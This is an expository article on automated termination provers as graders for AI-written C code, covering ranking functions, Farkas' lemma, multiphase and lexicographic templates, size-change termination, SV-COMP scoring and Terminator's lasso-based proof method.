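# Automated termination provers as graders for general-purpose code

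## What a termination prover decides about a program

A termination prover is a program that tries to show, without help from the programmer, that another program halts on every input. The best-known provers for ordinary imperative code, including AProVE, Ultimate Automizer, T2 and PROTON, work mainly on C. They are tools for formal verification, which proves properties of software mathematically instead of testing its behaviour on sample inputs. Alan Turing described their core proof method in 1949, and Robert Floyd developed it further in the 1960s.

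AI systems now write a good deal of code in C, Java and Python, whose compilers and interpreters accept programs whether or not they halt. People who train these systems or decide whether to merge their output want to grade the code without a human reading it, and they usually do so with tests. A termination proof would cover all inputs, which tests cannot do. A prover's usefulness as a grader depends on exactly what it decides and how often it reaches a decision.

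Suppose a user asks an AI system for a C function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and gets this version of Euclid's algorithm:

```c
unsigned gcd(unsigned a, unsigned b) {
    while (a != b) {
        if (a > b) a = a - b;
        else       b = b - a;
    }
    return a;
}
```

On the inputs 12 and 18, the loop runs twice, through (12, 6) to (6, 6), and the function returns 6. The prover's task is to decide whether the function halts for every pair of inputs. It does not, because on 0 and 5 the loop subtracts 0 from 5, gets 5, and repeats that step forever.

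### Three questions about halting

A test can sometimes show that a program halts on a given input, because the run ends. But if the run is still going after a second, the tester has learned very little. For example, `gcd(1, 4294967295)`, whose second argument is the largest 32-bit unsigned integer, subtracts 1 in each iteration. The loop therefore needs 4,294,967,294 iterations, which take more than four seconds at a billion iterations per second. A test harness with a one-second limit kills both this run, which would have finished, and `gcd(0, 5)`, which would not, with the same visible result.

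Whether a program halts on all inputs is out of reach for testing altogether. Two 32-bit numbers make about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a machine that tested a billion pairs per second would need more than 580 years. Sampling doesn't help much either. The function hangs when exactly one of its inputs is zero, which is about one pair in two billion, so a harness that drew its inputs uniformly at random would very probably miss the bug. (A careful human would try zero. The trouble is that not every bug sits at a value that a careful human would try.)

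Requiring a program to always finish within a time limit is stricter than requiring it to terminate. A single timeout refutes the claim that every call finishes within a second, but it doesn't show whether the program terminates. No number of passed tests can settle either claim. A proof of termination doesn't show that a program is fast, since a loop that takes a thousand years to finish still terminates.

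A program that reads input while it runs can have many possible executions. In the lecture notes *Termination Analysis*, Urban distinguishes programs that *may* terminate, meaning that at least one execution is finite, from programs that *must* terminate, meaning that all executions are finite. Termination provers check whether a program must terminate. A loop that asks the user for commands until the user types "quit" therefore counts as non-terminating, because the user might never type it.

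### Verdicts and soundness

A prover gives one of three verdicts. "Terminates" means that every execution ends, and "does not terminate" means that at least one input leads to an execution that never ends. The right verdict for `gcd` is "does not terminate", even though the function halts on almost all of its inputs. "Unknown" means that the prover established neither, including when it ran out of time or memory, or crashed. Every prover needs this third verdict because termination is undecidable.

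A prover is sound if its "terminates" and "does not terminate" verdicts are never wrong, so a tool that printed "unknown" for every program would be sound. Soundness is always relative to a model of the programming language, which is the set of assumptions about what each statement does. The main public test of these tools is the C termination category of the yearly Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). Under the rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, the function `malloc`, which C programs call to request memory, always returns a valid pointer. A loop that keeps calling `malloc` until a call succeeds therefore ends after one iteration in the SV-COMP model, and "terminates" is the correct verdict, even though the loop can run forever on a real machine with no memory left.

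The verdict also covers nothing about the program except whether it ends. SV-COMP counts a call to `abort`, which stops the program immediately, as termination. A version of `gcd` whose whole body is `return 0;` terminates, and so does one that calls `abort` on every input.

### Why a falling quantity proves termination

The standard proof that a loop ends looks for a quantity that falls at every iteration and cannot fall forever. A counting loop shows how this works:

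```c
int i = 0, n = 11;
while (i < n) i = i + 5;
```

A prover first turns the loop into a transition relation, a formula that relates the variables before one iteration to the variables after it. By convention a prime marks the later value. For this loop the formula is

i < n  and  i′ = i + 5  and  n′ = n.

The quantity n − i starts at 11 and falls to 6, then 1, then −4, at which point i is 15, the condition i < n is false and the loop stops. This follows from two facts about the transition relation. An iteration can start only while i < n, which means n − i is at least 1, and each iteration lowers n − i by 5.

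A function of the program's variables with these two properties is a ranking function; programmers also say measure or variant. Write f for the function, s for the state of the variables before an iteration and s′ for the state after it. For integer-valued f the conditions are that, whenever the loop can step from s to s′,

f(s) ≥ 0  and  f(s′) ≤ f(s) − 1.

If such a function exists, the loop terminates. Suppose instead that it ran forever, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Every state would have a successor, so f would be at least 0 in all of them. But f drops by at least 1 per step, so after f(s₀) + 1 steps it would be at most −1, which contradicts the first condition. In the counting loop f(s₀) is 11, so this gives a bound of 12 iterations. The loop takes only three because f drops by 5 each time.

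The argument works for any values, integers or not, whose ordering is well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite descending chain. The natural numbers are well-founded under their usual ordering. The definition above requires f(s) ≥ 0 because the integers as a whole contain the infinite descending chain 0, −1, −2, and so on. The positive fractions are not well-founded either, since 1, ½, ¼ and so on also decreases forever. *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* gives the general definition of a ranking function as a function ρ from program states into a well-founded set, with ρ(s) > ρ(s′) whenever the program can step from s to s′.

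Pairs of natural numbers are well-founded under dictionary order, which compares the first components and uses the second only to break ties. A prover can use such pairs to show that a program terminates even when a variable sometimes increases. For example, if a nested loop resets its inner counter each time the outer counter decreases, the pair (outer, inner) still decreases at every step.

The `gcd` function needs one thing more. The obvious candidate for a ranking function is the sum a + b, because each iteration subtracts the smaller number from the larger. If the smaller number is 0, however, the sum stays where it is, and that is exactly the bug. Suppose the AI system repairs the function with a first line that deals with zeros:

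```c
if (a == 0 || b == 0) return a + b;
```

Both variables are now positive when the loop begins, and they stay positive because a larger number minus a smaller one is positive. A fact that holds every time execution reaches a given point in the program is called an invariant. Given the invariant a > 0 and b > 0, the sum falls by at least 1 at each iteration and never drops below 2, so the repaired function halts on every input. The ranking function is the same as in the broken version, but the invariant makes it valid. Much of the work in real termination proofs goes into finding invariants.

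### Who has to find the measure

In some languages, the programmer supplies the measure. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its tutorial page *Termination* explains that the programmer can attach a `decreases` clause to a loop or a recursive function. For a loop that counts i up to n, the clause is `decreases n - i`. Dafny then tries to prove that the value gets smaller on each iteration and that the loop does not run again once the value is negative. If the proof fails, Dafny reports an error. The clause is optional for common patterns. For example, when a loop condition has the form A < B and the programmer supplies no measure, Dafny tries B − A.

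An author can also tell Dafny not to attempt a termination proof by writing `decreases *`. Any method that contains a loop with this clause must carry the clause too. Dafny's example is a loop that halves n when n is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 when n is odd, until n reaches 1. Whether this loop ends for every starting value is the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, so the verifier can't realistically be expected to prove that it does. The clause also suits servers and stream processors that are meant to run forever.

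Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, requires a justification for each recursive function because unrestricted recursion would make its logic inconsistent. As Lean's *Recursive Definitions* explains, an infinite loop could pass as a value of a type that has no values, and any theorem can be derived from such a value. Lean's *Well Founded Recursion* describes two clauses that programmers can use to supply the justification by hand. `termination_by` names a measure, and `decreasing_by` contains the proof that the measure falls at each recursive call. Without these clauses, Lean searches for a measure among the function's parameters, differences between expressions that the code compares, and tuples of these. Programmers can avoid the proof by marking a function `partial`, which keeps it usable in compiled code but prevents them from reasoning in Lean's logic about what it computes.

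A small change in how a program is written can make the search for a termination proof fail. Lean's reference manual shows a function that counts down from n to 0. Lean accepts the function when the test for zero is `n = 0` but rejects it when the test is `n == 0`, even though both versions compute the same thing and halt. The rejection is closer to "unknown" than to "does not terminate", so a grader would be wrong to treat it as a fault in the program's behaviour.

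C, Java and Python have no such clause, but verification tools can add one. Diffblue's documentation for the C verifier CBMC describes an annotation, `__CPROVER_decreases`, that states a measure for a loop. Code rarely comes with such annotations, so a termination prover usually has to find the proof itself, which is harder than checking one. Given the repaired `gcd`, its invariant and the measure a + b, the proof can be checked routinely by an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays or bit strings can be satisfied. The solver looks for values that satisfy the invariant and the transition relation but do not lower the sum. If there are none, the proof is valid. Given only the C code, the tool must find both the measure and the invariant. A suitable measure always exists if the loop halts, such as the number of remaining iterations for a loop with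 no input inside it. But a prover can't use that number without already knowing that it is finite.

### The SV-COMP termination task

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the competition's fifteenth edition, which ran 61 verifiers on C programs and checked six properties. One of the six is that the program always terminates. The rules write this as "F end", a temporal logic formula meaning that every path through the program eventually reaches an end. A counterexample is an infinite execution. The competition checks termination only for C programs. Its Java tasks concern assertions and runtime exceptions, and it has no Python tasks.

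Each task is a complete program with a `main` function, so a single function such as `gcd` needs a wrapper. Inputs come from special functions that may return any value of their type:

```c
int main() {
    unsigned a = __VERIFIER_nondet_uint();
    unsigned b = __VERIFIER_nondet_uint();
    gcd(a, b);
    return 0;
}
```

A verdict of "terminates" is correct only if the program ends for every value these calls could return. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,328 termination tasks in the 2025 edition, of which about 66% terminate and 34% do not. The programs range from small synthetic loops to real-world code, and the categories cover bit-precise arithmetic, complicated control flow and dynamically allocated memory.

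For each task a verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. The points are as follows.

| Verdict | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "terminates" | +2 | −32 |
| "does not terminate" | +1, with a valid witness | −16 |
| "unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A witness is a machine-readable justification that a second tool can check. For non-termination, it describes a path into a cycle that the program can repeat forever. A correct "does not terminate" answer earns no points unless a checker confirms its witness. SV-COMP did not require a confirmed witness for a correct "terminates" answer in 2026, but it has announced that checking those witnesses will be mandatory from 2027.

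As the table shows, SV-COMP gives more points for proofs, because it expects proving correctness to be harder than finding errors. It penalizes wrong answers heavily so that one correct answer cannot make up for one wrong one. If a tool is right with probability p, the verdict "terminates" earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same, assuming that the witness passes. Below it, "unknown" is the better answer. A tool that answered "terminates" for all 2,328 tasks of 2025 would be right about two times in three, and its raw total would be more than 22,000 points below zero.

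## Finding a ranking function for a single loop

To prove that a C program terminates, a prover has to find a ranking function itself. There are infinitely many candidates, so most tools restrict the search to a template, a fixed shape with unknown coefficients, and use a solver to find the coefficients. The simplest template is linear, which means f(x) = a·x + c for a loop with one variable and f(x, y) = a·x + b·y + c for two. The function n − i, which ranked the counting loop, has this shape. The basic methods work on one loop at a time and treat its variables as mathematical integers, which never overflow.

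### Farkas' lemma and the search for coefficients

Consider a loop that repeatedly subtracts y from x:

```c
while (x >= 0) x = x - y;
```

Suppose that the code before the loop returns early unless y is at least 1. The loop never changes y, so y ≥ 1 is an invariant. The prover writes the transition relation and the invariant as linear formulas:

x ≥ 0,  y ≥ 1,  x′ = x − y,  y′ = y.

Some code that does not look linear also fits this format. *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* gives the example `x = (2*x + 1) / 5`, where x is positive and C's integer division rounds down. Rounding down discards a remainder of at most 4, so the prover can write the assignment as 5x′ ≤ 2x + 1 and 5x′ ≥ 2x − 3.

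Next, the prover states the two conditions on a ranking function in terms of the template:

a·x + b·y + c ≥ 0
(a·x + b·y + c) − (a·x′ + b·y′ + c) ≥ 1.

Because x′ = x − y and y′ = y, the second condition simplifies to a·y ≥ 1.

The solver has to find only three numbers, a, b and c, but the conditions must hold in every state that satisfies the loop's formulas, and there are infinitely many of those. Farkas' lemma replaces this infinite set of conditions with a few equations. Let e₁, …, eₘ and e be linear expressions, such as 2x − y + 3, and suppose that at least one choice of values makes all of e₁, …, eₘ non-negative. Then e is non-negative for every such choice exactly when

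e = λ₀ + λ₁e₁ + … + λₘeₘ

for some numbers λ₀, …, λₘ that are all at least 0. For example, x ≥ 0 and y − 1 ≥ 0 together imply 2x + y ≥ 0, and the numbers that show it are 1, 2 and 1, because 2x + y = 1 + 2·x + 1·(y − 1).

One direction of the lemma is obvious, since a sum of non-negative terms is non-negative. The converse is the useful direction, because it means a solver can derive any linear consequence of the inequalities by multiplying them by non-negative numbers and adding them up. The lemma requires that the starting inequalities have a solution. If they have none, no iteration can start, and the loop terminates trivially.

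In the example, the starting inequalities are x ≥ 0 and y − 1 ≥ 0. By the lemma, the two conditions on f hold in every state exactly when there are non-negative numbers λ₀, λ₁, λ₂ and μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ with

a·x + b·y + c = λ₀ + λ₁·x + λ₂·(y − 1)
a·y − 1 = μ₀ + μ₁·x + μ₂·(y − 1).

The two sides of each equation must agree for all x and y, so their coefficients must match. The first equation gives a = λ₁, b = λ₂ and c = λ₀ − λ₂. The second gives μ₁ = 0, a = μ₂ and −1 = μ₀ − μ₂. The program variables are gone, and the remaining equations are linear in the unknown numbers. Together with the requirement that no λ or μ is negative, they reduce to

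a ≥ 1,  b ≥ 0,  c ≥ −b.

The simplest solution is a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, which gives the ranking function f = x. Starting from x = 7 and y = 3, x takes the values 7, 4 and 1, and the loop stops when x reaches −2.

Now suppose that the prover does not know that y ≥ 1. The only starting inequality left is x ≥ 0, and the second equation becomes

a·y − 1 = μ₀ + μ₁·x.

The right-hand side does not contain y, so a must be 0. Equating the constants then gives μ₀ = −1, but μ₀ cannot be negative. The equations have no solution, so no linear ranking function exists. Given the information the prover has, this is the correct result, because the loop runs forever when y is 0. The invariant y ≥ 0 would not help, since it still allows y = 0.

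A prover that overlooks the early return will therefore fail to prove termination for a program that always halts, even though its search for ranking functions works perfectly. *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (Bagnara, Mesnard and colleagues, 2010) assumes that an earlier analysis supplies the invariant. If that analysis finds nothing useful, the method still runs with "true" as the invariant, but the paper notes that non-trivial invariants are usually decisive for how much a termination analysis can prove.

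### Completeness and cost

In 2001, finding ranking functions was still largely manual work, and the available heuristics considered only expressions that already appeared in the program text. Colón and Sipma (2001), in *Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions*, showed how to search all linear expressions instead. Their algorithm uses the invariant to compute the set of linear expressions that have a lower bound, and the transition relation to compute the set of those that fall at every iteration. Any expression in both sets is a ranking function. Their running example, written in C, is

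```c
while (i <= 100 && j <= k) {
    int t = i;
    i = j;
    j = t + 1;
    k = k - 1;
}
```

The variable k falls at every iteration, but the loop condition gives it no fixed lower bound. One function the algorithm finds is −i − j + k. The condition i ≤ 100 keeps −i at −100 or above, and j ≤ k keeps k − j at 0 or above, so the expression is at least −100. Each iteration lowers it by 2. Adding 100 gives a function that is at least 0, as the definition requires. A heuristic limited to expressions in the program would not have found this function.

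The implementation handled simple systems easily but often ran out of memory on complex transition relations. It represented each set of expressions in two ways at once, and one representation can be exponentially larger than the other.

In 2004, Podelski and Rybalchenko published a method that reduces the search for a linear ranking function to linear programming, the problem of finding rational numbers that satisfy a system of linear inequalities. This problem can be solved in polynomial time. Sohn and Van Gelder had published a method for logic programs in 1991, but hardly anyone in termination analysis had noticed it. Bagnara and colleagues later proved that the 1991 method finds a linear ranking function under exactly the same conditions as the 2004 method.

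These methods are complete for linear ranking functions over the rationals, meaning they find one whenever one exists. When the search fails, the loop may still terminate, but a prover with no other method has to return "unknown".

Completeness over the rationals does not carry over to programs whose variables are integers. *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*, by Ben-Amram and Genaim, illustrates the gap with a loop that in C would read

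```c
while (y <= x && x + y >= 1) y = y - 2*x + 1;
```

The loop has no ranking function over the rationals, because it leaves x = y = ½ unchanged and runs forever. Over the integers, x + y is a ranking function. Adding the two loop conditions gives 2x ≥ 1, so an integer x must be at least 1. Each iteration lowers x + y by 2x − 1, which is then also at least 1. A prover that treats the variables as rationals can conclude only that x ≥ ½, and therefore that x + y does not rise.

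The rational method is still sound for integer programs, because a function that works for all rational values also works for all integers. To avoid missing functions, a tool can first replace the loop's inequalities with the tightest ones that hold for all of its integer transitions. In the example this adds x ≥ 1, and the rational method then succeeds. Computing these inequalities can take exponential time, but *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* identifies several common kinds of loop for which the integer problem takes only polynomial time.

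In general, deciding whether an integer loop has a linear ranking function is coNP-complete. If there is no such function, a short certificate can show it, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The hardness proof converts any system of linear inequalities into a loop that has a linear ranking function exactly when the system has no integer solution, which is already known to be coNP-hard to decide.

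The loop keeps the system's variables x and adds a variable z ≥ 0 for each inequality, which loosens that inequality by z. The loop runs as long as the loosened system holds, and its body leaves x unchanged and sets every z to 0. If the original system has an integer solution, the loop runs forever from that solution with every z at 0. If it has none, the loop can start only when at least one z is positive. The body then sets every z to 0, the condition fails, and the loop stops after one iteration, so the sum of the z variables is a ranking function. The construction works even when the system's variables can only be 0 or 1, so the difficulty comes from the number of variables, not the size of the numbers.

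These results all assume that the loop can start in any state that satisfies its formulas. If the prover must also consider which states the program can reach, it has to find invariants such as y ≥ 1, and the problem becomes much harder. Ben-Amram proved in *The Hardness of Finding Linear Ranking Functions for Lasso Programs* (2014) that deciding whether a loop with a given starting condition has a linear ranking function is PSPACE-hard over the rationals and EXPSPACE-hard over the integers. EXPSPACE-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. In practice, tools look for invariants with a separate analysis, which may miss some, and then use the ones they found to search for a ranking function.

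### A loop that no linear function ranks

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, motivate a tool in which a language model proposes ranking functions with this loop:

```c
while (x > 0) { x = x - y; y = y + 1; }
```

Both variables can start at any integer. If y starts negative, x grows at first. But y rises by 1 each iteration, so it eventually becomes positive, and from then on x falls until the loop stops.

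No linear function proves this. Suppose that f = a·x + b·y + c were a ranking function. One iteration lowers f by

(a·x + b·y + c) − (a·(x − y) + b·(y + 1) + c) = a·y − b.

This must be at least 1 for every integer y, since the loop can start with any y. If a were positive, a very negative y would break the condition, and if a were negative, a very large y would. So a = 0 and −b ≥ 1, which means b is negative. But then f = b·y + c drops below 0 when y is large enough, even though the loop can still run, for example with x = 1. This contradicts the requirement that f is at least 0 whenever an iteration can start.

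The function f = x is not a ranking function here because the starting value of y is unknown. If the program guaranteed that y is at least 1 before the loop, y would stay at least 1, each iteration would lower x by at least 1, and f = x would be a ranking function again.

### Multiphase ranking functions

The pair (−y, x) works for any starting values. The first component, −y, falls by 1 at every iteration. Once it is negative, y is at least 1, and x falls at every iteration from then on. The table shows the run that starts from x = 1 and y = −2.

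| x | y | −y | What proves progress in the next iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | −y falls from 2 to 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −y falls from 1 to 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −y falls from 0 to −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | x falls from 4 to 3 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | x falls from 3 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | x falls from 1 to −2 |
| −2 | 4 | −4 | none: the loop has stopped |

A tuple of this kind is a multiphase ranking function. For a tuple (f₁, …, f_d) of linear functions, the definition requires that for every possible iteration from state s to state s′ there is a position i such that

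- fᵢ(s) ≥ 0,
- f₁, …, fᵢ all fall by at least 1 between s and s′, and
- f₁(s), …, fᵢ₋₁(s) are all negative.

The first function falls at every iteration, so it becomes negative after finitely many steps and stays negative. From then on, the second function falls at every iteration until it is negative too, and so on. There are only d functions, so the loop must stop.

A multiphase ranking function can prove termination even when a variable grows a lot before the loop ends. If the loop starts with x = 1 and y = −1000, x climbs to 500,501 before it begins to fall. The loop still finishes after 2,002 iterations, because x's downward steps grow at the same rate as its upward steps shrank. Ben-Amram and Genaim (2017) proved in *On Multiphase-Linear Ranking Functions* that if a loop without branches has a multiphase ranking function, the number of iterations is at most linear in the starting values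 of its variables.

Finding multiphase functions takes more work than finding a single linear one. *Ranking Templates for Linear Loops* (Leike and Heizmann, 2015) starts from a template for a chosen number of phases. For two phases, one condition is that f₂ must fall if f₁ is no longer positive. The unknown coefficients of f₁ now appear among the starting inequalities, where the λs multiply them. The resulting equations contain products of unknowns, so linear programming no longer suffices, and Leike and Heizmann use an SMT solver that can handle such products. They eliminate the program variables with Motzkin's theorem, which extends Farkas' lemma to strict inequalities such as x > 0.

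Their nested template avoids the products for many loops. It replaces the "if" with the single condition

f₂(s′) < f₂(s) + f₁(s).

While f₁ is positive, f₂ may rise, but by less than the current value of f₁. Once f₁ is zero or negative, f₂ has to fall. For the loop above, f₁ = 1 − y and f₂ = x satisfy the condition, because x − y is less than x + (1 − y). The inequality is strict, so f₁ needs the extra 1. With f₁ = −y, the two sides would be equal. Since there is no "if", linear constraint solving is enough. Ben-Amram and Genaim proved that, for loops without branches, a search over the rationals needs to consider only nested functions. For a given maximum number of phases, the search therefore takes polynomial time over the rationals, while the decision problem over the integers is again coNP-complete.

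The tool still has to choose the maximum number of phases. Ben-Amram and Genaim left open whether one can compute in advance how many phases a loop could need. A tool that has tried up to four phases without success can't rule out that five would work.

For some loops no number of phases is enough. Leike and Heizmann give this one:

```c
while (p > q && q > 1) { p = 2*p; q = 3*q; }
```

The loop terminates because q grows faster than p and eventually overtakes it, but phases cannot prove this. A function of the form p − k·q, with a fixed positive k, is non-negative while p is at least k·q. One iteration turns it into 2p − 3k·q, which is lower only if p is less than 2k·q. Each such function therefore covers only states where the ratio of p to q is between k and 2k. The ratio can start arbitrarily high, so no fixed number of these functions covers every run. Leike and Heizmann prove that no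 other linear functions do better. If the loop condition also contained p ≤ 4q, the three functions p − 4q, p − 2q and p − q would be enough.

### Lexicographic ranking functions

Multiphase functions also fail on loops that keep switching between two kinds of progress. The following example has the structure of one in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*:

```c
while (x >= 0 && y >= 0) {
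    if (__VERIFIER_nondet_int()) {
        x = x - 1;
        y = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
    } else {
        y = y - 1;
    }
}
```

The first branch lowers x and replaces y with an arbitrary integer. The second lowers y and leaves x unchanged. The pair (x, y) therefore falls in dictionary order at every iteration. The program can alternate between the two branches, but each pass through the first uses up one unit of x, and y can fall only finitely many times between two such passes.

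No single linear function a·x + b·y + c decreases in both branches. The first branch can make y arbitrarily large or small, so b must be 0, and then the second branch does not change the function. The same argument rules out every multiphase function, because its first component would have to decrease at every iteration.

A lexicographic ranking function is a tuple (f₁, …, f_d) of linear functions such that, at every iteration, some fᵢ is at least 0 and falls by at least 1, while f₁, …, fᵢ₋₁ do not rise. The functions after fᵢ can change by any amount. In the example, y may jump to a million whenever x falls.

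Published definitions of a lexicographic ranking function differ in whether the other functions must also be non-negative, and this affects which loops a tool can prove. Leike and Heizmann require all components to be positive whenever the loop can run, because looser definitions would make the formulas for their solver exponentially larger. Under this rule, the two-phase loop `x = x - y; y = y + 1` has no lexicographic ranking function. Its y can take any value, so a linear function that is always positive cannot depend on y and must have the form a·x + c with a ≥ 0. When y is negative, the loop increases x, so no function of this form falls.

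Bradley, Manna and Sipma published a more flexible definition in 2005, which requires only the falling component to be non-negative. The pair (−y, x) would meet that requirement for the two-phase loop. But their method also ties each component to one path through the loop body, so it can't use a pair for a loop without branches, which has only one path. Ben-Amram and Genaim showed that for such loops, lexicographic functions prove termination only where multiphase functions also can, even under the most permissive lexicographic definition.

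Finding a lexicographic ranking function is about as hard as finding a single linear one. Ben-Amram and Genaim (2015) proved in *Complexity of Bradley-Manna-Sipma Lexicographic Ranking Functions* that finding one of Bradley, Manna and Sipma's functions takes polynomial time over the rationals, and that deciding whether one exists is coNP-complete over the integers. Keeping the tuple short is harder, which matters for tools that use the tuple to bound the number of iterations. Even deciding whether two components are enough is NP-complete over the rationals.

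Some loops have no ranking function that fits either the multiphase template or Leike and Heizmann's lexicographic template. In one of their examples, each iteration lowers the smaller of two positive variables by 1 and sets the other to an arbitrary value. The minimum of the two always falls, but it is not a linear function, and the variable that holds the minimum can change any number of times. Their piecewise template handles this loop by using one linear function in one part of the state space and another elsewhere. They also show how to combine templates, for example into a lexicographic tuple whose first component has two phases. Other templates multiply program variables together, which takes the search beyond linear arithmetic. A tool can find only functions that fit the template it was given, and each richer template gives the solver more unknowns.

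### Size-change termination

In 2001, Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram introduced size-change termination, a method that does not construct a ranking function. It records only which values get smaller from one step to the next, and checks that any infinite run would make some value fall infinitely often, which is impossible if the values are natural numbers.

Consider a loop that swaps two variables and subtracts 1 from one of them:

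```c
while (x > 0 && y > 0) { int t = x; x = y; y = t - 1; }
```

For each step, the method draws a graph with arrows from old values to new ones and labels each arrow "smaller" or "no larger". The new x equals the old y, so the arrow from y to x is labelled "no larger". The new y is the old x minus 1, so the arrow from x to y is labelled "smaller". Neither variable is sure to fall in a single iteration. If x = 1 and y = 5, for example, x rises to 5. Joining two copies of the graph end to end shows that both variables fall over every two iterations, so in an infinite run both would fall forever.

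In a program with several branches or recursive calls, the algorithm joins the graphs of all possible sequences of steps. This process ends because a fixed set of variables allows only finitely many different graphs. The algorithm then checks every graph that leads from a program point back to the same point and does not change when joined to itself. The program terminates if each of these graphs has an arrow labelled "smaller" from some variable to itself. This test is decidable, unlike termination, but it is PSPACE-complete.

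The method needs no template and copes well with values that change places, but the graphs don't record how much values change or under what conditions. In the two-phase loop, x may rise or fall depending on the sign of y, and y always rises, so the graph has no arrows and the answer is "unknown". Even the counting loop that raises i towards n fails, because neither i nor n gets smaller, unless the tool also tracks the difference n − i.

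## Proving whole programs: Terminator, T2 and Ultimate Automizer

The methods so far rank one loop at a time, but most programs contain several loops, often one inside another, and functions that call each other. The following program has the loop structure of bubble sort, without the array that a real version would sort:

```c
int i = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
while (i > 0) {
    int j = 1;
    while (j < i) j = j + 1;
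    i = i - 1;
}
```

If i starts at 3, the inner loop raises j from 1 to 3, i drops to 2, j goes back to 1, and this repeats until i is 0. Each loop is easy to handle by itself, because every pass through the inner loop lowers i − j and every pass through the outer loop lowers i. But neither expression ranks the whole program. The inner loop leaves i unchanged, and i − j can rise when a new outer iteration begins, as it does from 0 to 1 when the program goes from i = 3, j = 3 to i = 2, j = 1.

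Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski (2014), in *Termination Analysis by Learning Terminating Programs*, use this program as their running example and give two functions that do work: the quadratic function i² − j, and the pair (i, i − j) in dictionary order. In a program with thousands of lines, a single such function would have to account for every loop and every route between loops. Terminator, T2 and Ultimate Automizer instead rank one cycle at a time, then check whether the ranked cycles cover everything the program can do.

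### How Terminator uses a safety checker

*Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) presented Terminator, a Microsoft Research prover for C. Terminator collects many small ranking functions and uses a safety checker for the harder part of the proof. A safety checker is a tool that proves a program never reaches a bad state, such as a failed assertion.

A program's text is finite, so an infinite run must return to some point in it infinitely often. Terminator therefore picks a set of points such that every loop passes through at least one of them. In the bubble sort program, the inner test `j < i` is enough, because every outer iteration evaluates it at least once. Terminator then looks for a condition T that holds between any state at this point and any later state there. It starts with a T that is always false and extends it step by step.

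To test a candidate T, Terminator rewrites the program so that it saves the variables at one visit and compares them with the current values at every later visit:

```c
int saved = 0, i0, j0;
int i = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
while (i > 0) {
    int j = 1;
    while (1) {
        if (saved) assert(T);
        else if (__VERIFIER_nondet_int()) { saved = 1; i0 = i; j0 = j; }
        if (j >= i) break;
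        j = j + 1;
    }
    i = i - 1;
}
```

The safety checker must account for every value the nondeterministic call can return, so it covers every choice of which visit to save. The assertion always holds if and only if T holds between every state at the inner test and every later state there.

On this program, Terminator needs three rounds.

1. T is false, so the first comparison fails. The checker reports a run that saves i = 2, j = 1, executes the inner loop body once, and fails at i = 2, j = 2. Terminator splits this run at the moment of saving. The part before it is the stem and the part after it is the cycle, and together they form a lasso, an execution path that ends by repeating its cycle forever. The ranking step, which uses the methods for single loops, returns i − j for this cycle. T becomes "i − j was at least 0 and has fallen".
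2. The checker finds a run that saves i = 3, j = 3, leaves the inner loop, lowers i to 2 and resets j to 1. Here i − j has risen, so the assertion fails. The ranking step returns i for this cycle, and T becomes "i − j was at least 0 and has fallen, or i was at least 0 and has fallen".
3. The checker finds no failing run. If the program is still in the same outer iteration, i is unchanged and j has risen, so i − j has fallen. Otherwise i has fallen. The verdict is "terminates".

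Terminator can add any well-founded relation to T without risking a wrong proof, because the safety checker still has to confirm that T covers every pair of states. A poor guess only wastes time. Cook and colleagues rely on this to handle pointers. The ranking step doesn't model pointers, so it may treat `*p` and `x` as the same number after a run in which p pointed to x. If p can also point elsewhere, the safety checker finds a run in which it does, and Terminator does another round.

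The same scheme covers procedures, because the safety checker follows calls and returns. One example program contains Ackermann's function, which calls itself at more than one place. Terminator ranked one recursive call by the argument y and another by x. When Cook and colleagues removed the statement that lowers x, Terminator could no longer prove termination and returned a lasso through the call it had ranked by x.

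Terminator can fail to reach a verdict at two steps. The safety checker may run out of time or memory, since proving that an assertion never fails is undecidable. The ranking step may find no ranking function for a cycle. If the inner loop were Leike and Heizmann's loop that doubles p and triples q, a prover that can find only multiphase functions would stop in the first round with no verdict for the whole program, even though the outer loop is easy.

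The published algorithm returns "not terminating" if the cycle's relation is not well-founded. In practice, Terminator reported a possible bug whenever it failed to find a ranking function, which is much weaker evidence of nontermination. Under the three-verdict scheme, such a report counts as "unknown" unless the tool also proves that the cycle can repeat forever.

### Transition invariants and Ramsey's theorem

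Terminator compares every state with every later state because comparing neighbouring states is not enough. The following loop shows why:

```c
while (x > 0 && y > 0) {
    if (__VERIFIER_nondet_int()) { x = x - 1; y = y + 1; }
    else                         { x = x + 1; y = y - 1; }
}
```

Each iteration lowers either x or y, and both are positive whenever an iteration starts. Yet a run can alternate between the two branches forever, going from (2, 2) to (1, 3) and back. Terminator's check detects the problem because neither variable is lower after two iterations.

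*Transition Invariants* (Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2004) supplied the theory behind this check. A transition invariant is a relation that contains every pair of states (s, t) such that the program can reach s and then get to t in one or more steps. A relation is disjunctively well-founded if it is a finite union of well-founded relations, T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ. In the bubble sort program, T₁ contains the pairs in which i − j falls from a non-negative value, and T₂ contains the pairs in which i falls from a non-negative value. The union itself need not be well-founded, and "x falls or y falls" in the loop above is an example of one that isn't. Podelski and Rybalchenko proved that a program terminates exactly when it has a disjunctively well-founded transition invariant.

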